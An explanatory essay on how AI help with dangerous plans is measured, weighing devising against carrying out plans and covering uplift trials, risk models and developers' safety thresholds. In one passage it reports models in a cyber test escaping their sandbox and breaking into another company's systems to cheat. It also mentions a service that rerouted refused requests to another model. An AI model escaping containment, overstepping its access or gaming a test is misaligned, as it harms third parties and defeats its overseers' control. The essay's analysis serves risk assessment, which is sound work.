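# Can AI Systems Devise Dangerous Plans or Only Carry Out Given Ones, and How Is Their Help Measured?

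## What is the difference between devising a dangerous plan and carrying one out?

General-purpose AI systems, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, can answer scientific questions, write software and, increasingly, operate a computer by themselves. Governments and AI companies worry that these skills could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a deliberately started epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and many large developers now test new models for this risk before release. An AI system could help carry out a given plan, which means following a method that somebody has already described or helping a person follow it. It could also devise a plan, which means producing the method itself, starting from only a goal or from no harmful goal at all.

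People easily confuse devising a dangerous plan with carrying one out, because "the AI came up with it" can mean several things. It helps to ask separately who supplies the plan, whether anyone has thought of it before, and who carries it out.

A plan may come from a person, a published source or the AI system. If a chatbot repeats a method from a textbook, it has passed on a plan that the textbook's author devised. A devised plan need not be new, since people often work out for themselves what others already know. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a Cold War case in which the Livermore laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and asked them for a credible weapon design, using only unclassified sources. The physicists had to devise the design themselves, but it would not have been new to the laboratory,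 which already designed such weapons.

A person with AI help or an AI agent may carry out a dangerous plan. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent may execute an old plan that a person gives it, or a person may execute a new plan from an AI system without further help. The field's vocabulary does not always distinguish devising a plan from carrying it out. The same glossary defines "autonomous planning" as the ability to "develop and execute multi-step strategies", which covers both.

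### From following to devising

Following complete instructions and forming a goal unasked are the two ends of a scale. A cook can illustrate every step of it.

| Step | What the cook does | What the cook starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Follow complete instructions | Makes a hollandaise sauce from a good cookbook | The goal, the dish and every step |
| Repair them when a step fails | Sees the sauce curdle, works out that the pan was too hot, and saves it | The full recipe, and a failure it does not cover |
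| Fill in missing steps | Makes the sauce from a grandmother's card that lists only ingredients | The goal, the dish and part of the method |
| Choose among known approaches | Needs a sauce for a guest who cannot eat eggs, picks one from the shelf of cookbooks and adapts it | The goal and a stock of recipes |
| Devise an approach from a goal | Wants a rich sauce without eggs, butter or cream, finds no recipe that suits, and invents one | The goal |
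| Form the goal unasked | Notices that the guests look hungry and starts cooking, though nobody has mentioned dinner | Nothing but the situation |

The first rows are plainly cases of carrying out a given plan, and the last two are cases of devising one. The rows in between differ by degree. A cook who has to supply nine of a recipe's ten steps has devised most of the method. The tasks in different rows also require some of the same skills. A cook needs some idea of why sauces thicken to save a curdled one, and the same knowledge helps in inventing a new sauce. An AI system's skill at repairing plans is therefore weak evidence that it can devise them.

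The rows are not ordered by difficulty or danger. Devising a plan can be easier than carrying it out, just as many people can invent a dish but cook it badly. And faithfully carrying out a complete, dangerous plan that someone else devised would be enough to cause a disaster.

### What written methods leave out

The first row is more demanding than it looks and hardly ever occurs in pure form, because written instructions are rarely complete. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and so store and copy it. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people pass it on mostly through practice and personal contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) traces the idea to the physical chemist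 Michael Polanyi and studies a Russian measurement that Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked such knowledge.

The classic case is a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or taken on someone who had worked there. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one of the traps. Builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, which made one of the leads too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held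 the component up, close to where it was needed.

The people with working lasers could not have written better instructions, because they did not fully know which details mattered. One laboratory gave the impression that certain electrodes needed very precise machining. A second laboratory found this impossible, but a third used lengths of aluminum banister rail with complete success.

Written methods in biology also leave out information needed to repeat an experiment. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to work without asking the original authors. Once laboratory work began, 67% of the new protocols needed changes, even though other scientists had already reviewed them,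 and the team finished only 50 of the 193 experiments. But much of the missing information was ordinary detail that the papers could have included, such as catalog numbers and cell densities. Tacit knowledge in the strict sense is only what would still be missing if such details had been written down.

Researchers disagree about how much remains and whether AI can supply it. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that past biological weapons programs failed less from a lack of technology than from a lack of tacit knowledge and the difficulty of making many kinds of expertise work together in one place. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier, since a language model can put into words many of the elements that make technical projects succeed.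 Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, call the concept "somewhat slippery", which makes the dispute harder to settle. The historical record seems to be good evidence about programs that could learn only from documents and their own staff, but it is weaker evidence about a person who can describe a failure to an AI system and get an answer within seconds.

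An AI system's answer helps only if it is correct and the person can use it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave volunteers without laboratory experience a harmless task at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In early runs, an AI system that took video and voice as well as text kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A later text-based setup seemed to fix this. The researchers distinguish knowledge-based uplift, such as a better description of what to do, from "real uplift", in which an untrained person becomes able to do it. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies.

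### Why a new plan may not work

Collins allowed for one exception to his finding about the laser, which was that a laboratory might re-invent the device without reading anything. Someone good enough at devising methods depends less on other people's instructions. But the inventor then has to find out whether the invention works, with no earlier success to go by.

Studies of harmless research ideas show that a plan can look much better on paper than in practice. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarizes early studies in which readers found the ideas of large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) highly novel but often less feasible than those of human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or a model. Reviewers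 scored the ideas before and after they were carried out. Scores for the models' ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but judging an untried idea by reading it is hard for any model, and for people.

Biological designs need repeated testing in the real world, and the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". By contrast, whole cyber operations take place online and coding skills are relatively easy to check, as Carter Musheno points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. An AI agent whose idea fails on a computer can try another without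 waiting for a laboratory. The same skill at devising plans may therefore lead to working results much sooner in computer security than in biology.

### The terms that testers use

Many tests of dangerous help aim at uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Performance with those other tools, usually the internet without AI, is the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

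U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

If U is 1, the AI system made no difference. If 25% of people with AI finish a task and 10% of those without it do, U is 2.5. If nobody can do the task without AI and some can do it with AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. "Novel" here refers to the person's ability, and the task itself may be decades old. Because the ratio measures improvement in a person's performance, it fits badly where an agent devises a plan and carries it out alone.

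Much depends on whether the person is a novice or an expert. A novice has at most basic technical training and an expert has years of practice in the relevant field, but the exact definitions vary from study to study. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers. OpenAI's novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", Microsoft's expert has a doctoral-level education in a related field, and some policies describe no particular attacker. Threats can also be known, meaning that somebody has made or described them before, or novel. Some companies set separate safety thresholds for the two.

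Zhang distinguishes three main methods of testing. In an automated evaluation, the model takes a test alone, and the testers score it against an answer key or a measured outcome. This is easy to repeat on every new model, but it captures little of the back-and-forth between a person and a chatbot. The format can also change what the test measures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, with questions that should baffle anyone outside the field. Writing down such a question and its answer makes the knowledge, strictly speaking, explicit, so a high score is better evidence that the model knows rare facts than that it has laboratory skill.

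In expert red teaming, specialists question a model to find out what dangerous help it can give, then judge its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. In a human uplift trial, researchers test this directly by assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing their results. This is slow and expensive, and the findings depend heavily on the choice of participants, tasks and time limits.

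All three methods can underestimate a model if testers do too little elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability through better prompts, tools, time and computing budget. The number of attempts alone can determine the result. If a model solves a task in 2% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 10% of the time, and at least once in a hundred about 87% of the time. Zhang asks which figure matches a real attacker's patience and money, and finds that company policies seldom describe the attacker precisely enough to tell.

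Refusals can hide ability too. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some answers, so a low score may only mean that the model declined. Testers therefore often use a version from which the developer has removed the refusals and filters, which OpenAI calls "railfree". This is also a realistic test for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

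Everything so far concerns capability, which is what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Musheno notes that a model with no harmful tendencies can still be dangerous if it obediently helps a malicious user, and that a model that breaks rules may be too weak to do much damage. An incident in July 2026 involved both capability and propensity. OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information there that helped them cheat. People had set the test, but nobody had asked the models to break in. A capability test that gives a model a goal and scores the result can cover at most the first five rows of the cook's table. For the last row, testers have to watch what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

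## Why do risk estimates depend on the answer?

The danger of an AI system depends on more than its abilities. It also depends on who uses the system, how often they try to do harm and how much damage they can cause. Analysts usually multiply these quantities. The blog post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, from the research group SaferAI, models risk as the frequency of attacks times the probability of success times the harm per successful attack. Attackers differ widely in skill, so it makes sense to do the calculation for each group separately and add up the results:

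Expected harm = sum over all groups of (number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success)

Expected harm is an average, so an expected harm of 100 deaths a year could mean 100 deaths every year or a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a million deaths.

Help with a known plan mainly changes the figures for less skilled people. Some who would have failed now succeed, and others who would never have tried decide it is worth trying. Harm per success changes less because the plan is the same, although attackers may become able to take on bigger targets.

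Devising a new plan can raise the harm per success because nobody has prepared for the threat. Vaccines, the lists suppliers use to check suspicious orders, and many antivirus programs protect best against known threats. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products recognized it. The group was altering tools it already had, which suggests that even a modest ability to devise can defeat defenses built for known threats.

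Governments and scientists also protect the public by keeping some dangerous ideas unpublished. This works only while attackers cannot figure out the ideas themselves. An AI system that could do what Livermore asked of its three young physicists would weaken that protection for everyone at once, even if it never produced an idea new to the experts.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit GovAI, estimates the effect of some of these changes. He considers epidemics that one to five people start deliberately and that kill more than 10,000. His central estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help. This would rise to 14,000 if AI systems could coach people in the laboratory work and planning, and to 50,000 if they could also help find a suitable virus. His 90% range for the last figure runs from 3,000 to almost a million.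 The step from 14,000 to 50,000 covers more than devising, since Righetti's category of "virus discovery" includes bringing together sensitive results that scientists have already published.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding and causing 100 units of harm. Experts make 10 attempts, each with a 5% chance of succeeding and causing 1,000 units of harm. These figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

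| Case | Expected harm from novices | Expected harm from experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Novice success triples | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Expert success doubles | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Harm per success rises tenfold, for experts only | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Harm per success rises tenfold, for everyone | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Novice success triples, expert success doubles and everyone's harm rises tenfold | 3,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |

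Tripling novice success adds 200 units of harm, while doubling expert success adds 500. Helping the experts adds more harm despite the lower uplift ratio, so a trial's ratio alone cannot show which kind of help is more dangerous.

A tenfold rise in harm per success adds 4,500 units, even if only the experts can achieve it. Novices alone would add as much only if their chance of success rose 46-fold, to 4.6%. But an untried plan is more likely to fail. If the experts' new plan does ten times the harm per success but works a tenth as often, their total stays at 500.

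The starting figures matter just as much. With 100,000 novice attempts instead of 1,000, tripling novice success would add 20,000 units, more than all the other changes in the table combined. The changes also multiply one another when they occur together, so estimating the effect of each ability separately and adding up the increases gives too low a total.

### Whether to measure novices or experts

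Most research on uplift in biology has focused on novices, and people who work on biosecurity disagree about whether that is wise. Those who would rather test experts argue that experts benefit first, because they can judge a model's answers and already have the manual skills. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, people with training may have had the same help for a long time, and a company that waits for such a trial will add safeguards too late.

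Defenders of novice trials argue that potential attackers are far more numerous among the general public than among experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, a country of 300 million contains 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include, on average, 0.2. AI also changes less for experts, because some can already do what it would teach them. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw a lower barrier for less skilled actors and states as the main threat.

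Righetti's baseline assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to make an attempt as people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, whereas the argument from numbers depends on novices and experts being equally likely to try. Multiplying his central figures for each group's size, ability and likelihood of trying gives its number of capable attempts, ignoring attackers who are stopped. Without AI help, biologists with doctorates account for slightly more than half of all capable attempts. With AI coaching, science and engineering graduates account for about 70%. Experts would therefore be the group to watch at first, and less trained people later.

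That shift depends on Righetti's assumption that AI would let another 10% of science and engineering graduates do the laboratory work. A 2025 laboratory trial found no significant gain for novices, but it tested models from mid-2025.

Few attackers are publicly known, and most of them were skilled. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in the sciences. By one estimate that Righetti cites, it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. The main suspect in the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 was a government biodefense scientist. These cases support the view that trained people make the serious attempts. Aum's failures also suggest that such people can get stuck on particular problems, where expert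 advice might help most. But novices had little hope of success when these attacks took place, so the cases are a poor guide to how many novices would try if the work became easier.

Historically, states have been the ones to devise new biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a long history of state programs that used the latest science to design agents not previously seen in nature. An AI system that is good at devising such agents may therefore be most useful to organizations that already have laboratories and staff to test its ideas. If so, a trial with novices would show little of its effect.

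### What skilled scientists have used AI for

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described five cases of skilled users doing research with Claude that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic banned their accounts for violations of its rules, including evading its regional restrictions. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries because the users are working scientists and it does not assert that they intended harm.

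The help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. The proposed research had legitimate uses, and the filters did not block it. Writing a hypothesis and a study design from a general aim is closer to devising a plan than to following one, although a grant application is still far from a working result.

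In two cases involving toxic compounds, the filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these scientists were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A filter cannot reliably distinguish users who want one from users who want the other. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programs for vetted users.

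The cases show that trained scientists want this help and will go to some trouble to get it, but not that AI has brought an attack closer. Anthropic took them as evidence of sensitive research by state-linked groups that get around its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude." When it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

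### Marginal risk

Some attacks would happen without AI, and a fair estimate of AI's effect leaves them out. Marginal risk is the expected harm with an AI system minus the expected harm without it. In the invented example, the expected harm without AI is 600 units, and an AI system that triples novices' success rate has a marginal risk of 200 units.

The answer depends on what "without it" means. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who use AI with attackers who use little or none. A company deciding whether to release a model might instead compare it with the models its rivals already offer. Suppose two companies offer equally good models, and access to either one is enough to triple novice success. Withdrawing only one would change nothing, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of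 zero, even though the two models together add 200 units. Attackers do switch between models. In one of Anthropic's cases, the operator of a platform for researchers built a mechanism that redirected requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

A company can argue this way only if other models can do the same thing as its own. If its model is the first that can devise a certain kind of plan, the whole increase in risk counts as marginal risk, whichever baseline the company chooses.

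Marginal risk also depends on how defenders respond. Righetti's estimates describe the risk before anyone adds safeguards, and Murray and colleagues assume that defenses do not improve when they project attack success rates. Both sets of figures are therefore better guides to what safeguards need to prevent than to what will happen.

### From test scores to probabilities

Tests of AI systems mostly provide evidence about one term of the formula, the chance of success, and even that evidence is indirect. A high score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks, does not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm they would do. Stephen Turner, who is now at the University of Virginia and has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, reviewed several hundred works in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). His main argument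 is that we need to ask what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

Some who make or study the tests agree. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach the top scores on public biology benchmarks, but that the implications for risk are uncertain because the tests leave out many complications of real work. SecureBio, whose tests the leading AI companies use, calls the link between scores and real-world risk "an open question" in its *2025 in Review*. Scores still carry some information. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

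One way to bridge the gap is to ask people what they would conclude from a given test result. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had doctorates, and the best generalists gave similar answers to the experts'. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and experts to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of those without it.

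| Estimate | AI ability assumed | Event | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Coaching in laboratory work and planning | Deliberate epidemic by up to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Several, including matching a top team of virologists on a test | Human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
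| Parry and colleagues | Fivefold rise in novices' laboratory success | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

These figures are judgments about hypothetical abilities, and the people who made them disagreed widely. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the baseline estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

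In that survey, a fivefold rise in novice success only about doubled the estimated risk, probably because novices account for only part of it. In the invented example, making novices five times as successful raises the total from 600 to 1,000, because the experts' share stays the same. The forecasters' estimates also included the risk of accidental releases, which novices' new skills would presumably affect much less.

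GovAI has tried a similar approach for computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, respondents considered a world in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite tools. Their median estimate of the probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

Murray and colleagues built a more detailed link between scores and harm for nine kinds of cyberattack. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of connected quantities in which the probability of each value depends on the quantities that feed into it. If an attack has several stages and all of them are necessary, the network multiplies their probabilities:

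P(attack succeeds) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

If an attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 6.25% of the time. An AI system that made one stage certain would double that to 12.5%, and one that raised every stage to 75% would bring it to about 32%. Moderate help with every stage of a known plan can therefore raise the chance of success more than perfect help with one stage.

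Murray and colleagues connected the networks to test scores using tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks. For each task they asked how the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage would change if an AI system could solve that task but nothing harder. A simulation then repeatedly drew values at random from the answers to produce a range of yearly losses.

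Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best models of October 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. AI did not consistently favor either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers, so the results do not settle the dispute over whom to measure. The inputs are also weak. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and a language model playing five invented experts supplied the rest. Where both gave estimates, the increase in risk based on the humans' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

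A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts the value of estimating risk from benchmark scores. Experts who know an AI model well have richer information than its scores, the commenter argues, so it would be better to ask them directly about the outcome. The risk model's chain of estimates does let others check each link. But the scores may be too low if testing failed to bring out the AI model's full abilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's general approach, warns that the estimated chance of such insufficient elicitation could outweigh every other quantity in a network of estimates like this.

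In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) favor Bayesian networks because they can combine sparse data with expert opinion and update as new evidence arrives. They suggest checking whether a network would have predicted later incidents. They also warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand, and that deciding how much risk is intolerable is "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

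A network can also miss newly devised plans. Murray and colleagues took their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of known attack methods. Better help with any of those stages raises the estimate. If an AI system found a way to skip a stage, or a route not in the catalog, the estimate would stay the same until somebody redrew the network. Jackson and colleagues therefore call for regular reviews of a network's structure as well as its numbers.

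## How do AI companies' safety thresholds use the distinction?

AI companies publish capability thresholds, which describe what a dangerous model could do, and state how they will respond once a model meets one. They add safeguards on this basis without waiting for an estimate of total risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a lower threshold for models that help people with little training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that help with novel weapons. The higher thresholds roughly match the distinction between devising a plan and carrying one out, but a model can cross some of them without devising anything.

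### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of ability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical ability creates a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent".

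In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done without the model, using the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

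A model is Critical in biology and chemistry if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention once someone has connected it to the necessary equipment.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems, all without human intervention. It is also Critical if it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-protected targets when given only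 a high-level goal.

That last condition is the plainest published statement of the distinction, and it matches the fifth row of the cook's table, where the cook has a goal but no recipe. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious kind because they are "unpredictable and scarce". For the same reason, a new plan can raise the harm per successful attack.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. The definitions above come from the second version, from April 2025, and OpenAI kept using that version's High and Critical levels after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, repeats both Critical conditions for cybersecurity, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, lists separate tests for High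 and Critical biological abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This wording has not changed since February 2026. Anthropic has rewritten the higher threshold, CB-2, more than once.

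Its forerunner dates from March 2025, when version 2.1 of the policy added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the ability of "moderately resourced state programs" to develop weapons, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. It also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Version 2.2, of May 2025, changed only which insiders Anthropic's security had to guard against. Anthropic's explanation of that change reflects the argument that novices are a concern because there are many of them. It said its lower weapons threshold was about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft.

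In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and dropped the reference to states. It revised the threshold again in version 3.3 that May and kept the new wording in version 3.4 in July.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons |
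| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| Work covered | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process, from design to deployment |
| Potential harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
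| Compared with | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, in which the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |

Both versions have the heading "Novel chemical/biological weapons production", but version 3.0 did not explain what made a weapon novel. In effect, it counted a weapon as novel if its damage would exceed that of any recent catastrophe. Under version 3.3, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

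In its changelog, Anthropic explains only briefly that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is easier to test against, because testers can compare a model's work with a specialist's but cannot observe the damage from a weapon that does not exist. It also fits the view that past weapons programs failed mainly because they lacked expertise.

The revision lowered how harmful the weapon must be but raised how much the model must be able to do. A model that could replace the specialists in developing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold. A model that gave experts a lot of help with a far worse weapon, but could not replace the leading specialists, would have crossed only the old one. AI systems usually help with a job before they can replace the people who do it, so the second kind of model may well come first, in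 which case the revision made CB-2 harder to cross.

### What each threshold triggers

| Threshold | The company's stated response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical in either field | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
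| Anthropic, CB-1 | Maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes filters, exemptions for trusted users, searches for ways around the filters, and security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying threats and share policy recommendations with governments |

Only OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At CB-2, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat their safeguards or misuse a stolen model. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues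 that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

OpenAI's halt had its first test in August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further delays, which were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in by a different model. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on August 28, concluded by September 1 that Astra was Critical, and released Astra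 on September 3.

The threshold therefore had an effect, but some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether the controls OpenAI announced on August 7 count as having "specified" adequate safeguards, a judgment OpenAI made itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) interprets the framework as requiring safeguards even for internal use, which is a weaker demand than a halt.

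### Google DeepMind and the law

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift to people or groups with low to medium resources, and the level for cybersecurity concerns uplift with high-impact attacks. Both require the uplift to result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. These levels are closer to the expected-harm formula than to OpenAI's definitions, and neither depends on whether a plan is new or who devised it.

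California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a different distinction. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon, whether the weapon is known or novel, and cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

The distinction between known and novel threats does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document repeats both Critical definitions as "Tier 3". It also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

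### One ability or several?

"Novel" describes the threat, "expert" describes the person using the model, and "without human intervention" describes how the work gets done, so the terms refer to different abilities. Some invented examples show that a model could have any of these abilities without the others. The verdicts on these examples are based on the wording of the biology and chemistry thresholds.

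| Imagined model | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches novices through making a known weapon | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Makes a known biological weapon from start to finish without people, but has no new ideas | Probably | Yes | Probably | No |
| Invents weapons that nobody can get to work | No | No | No | No |
| Takes the place of a leading specialist on a well-funded team developing a novel weapon, but is no use to novices | No | Yes | No | Yes |
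| Enables a team that already has a leading specialist to develop a novel weapon | No | Yes | No | No |

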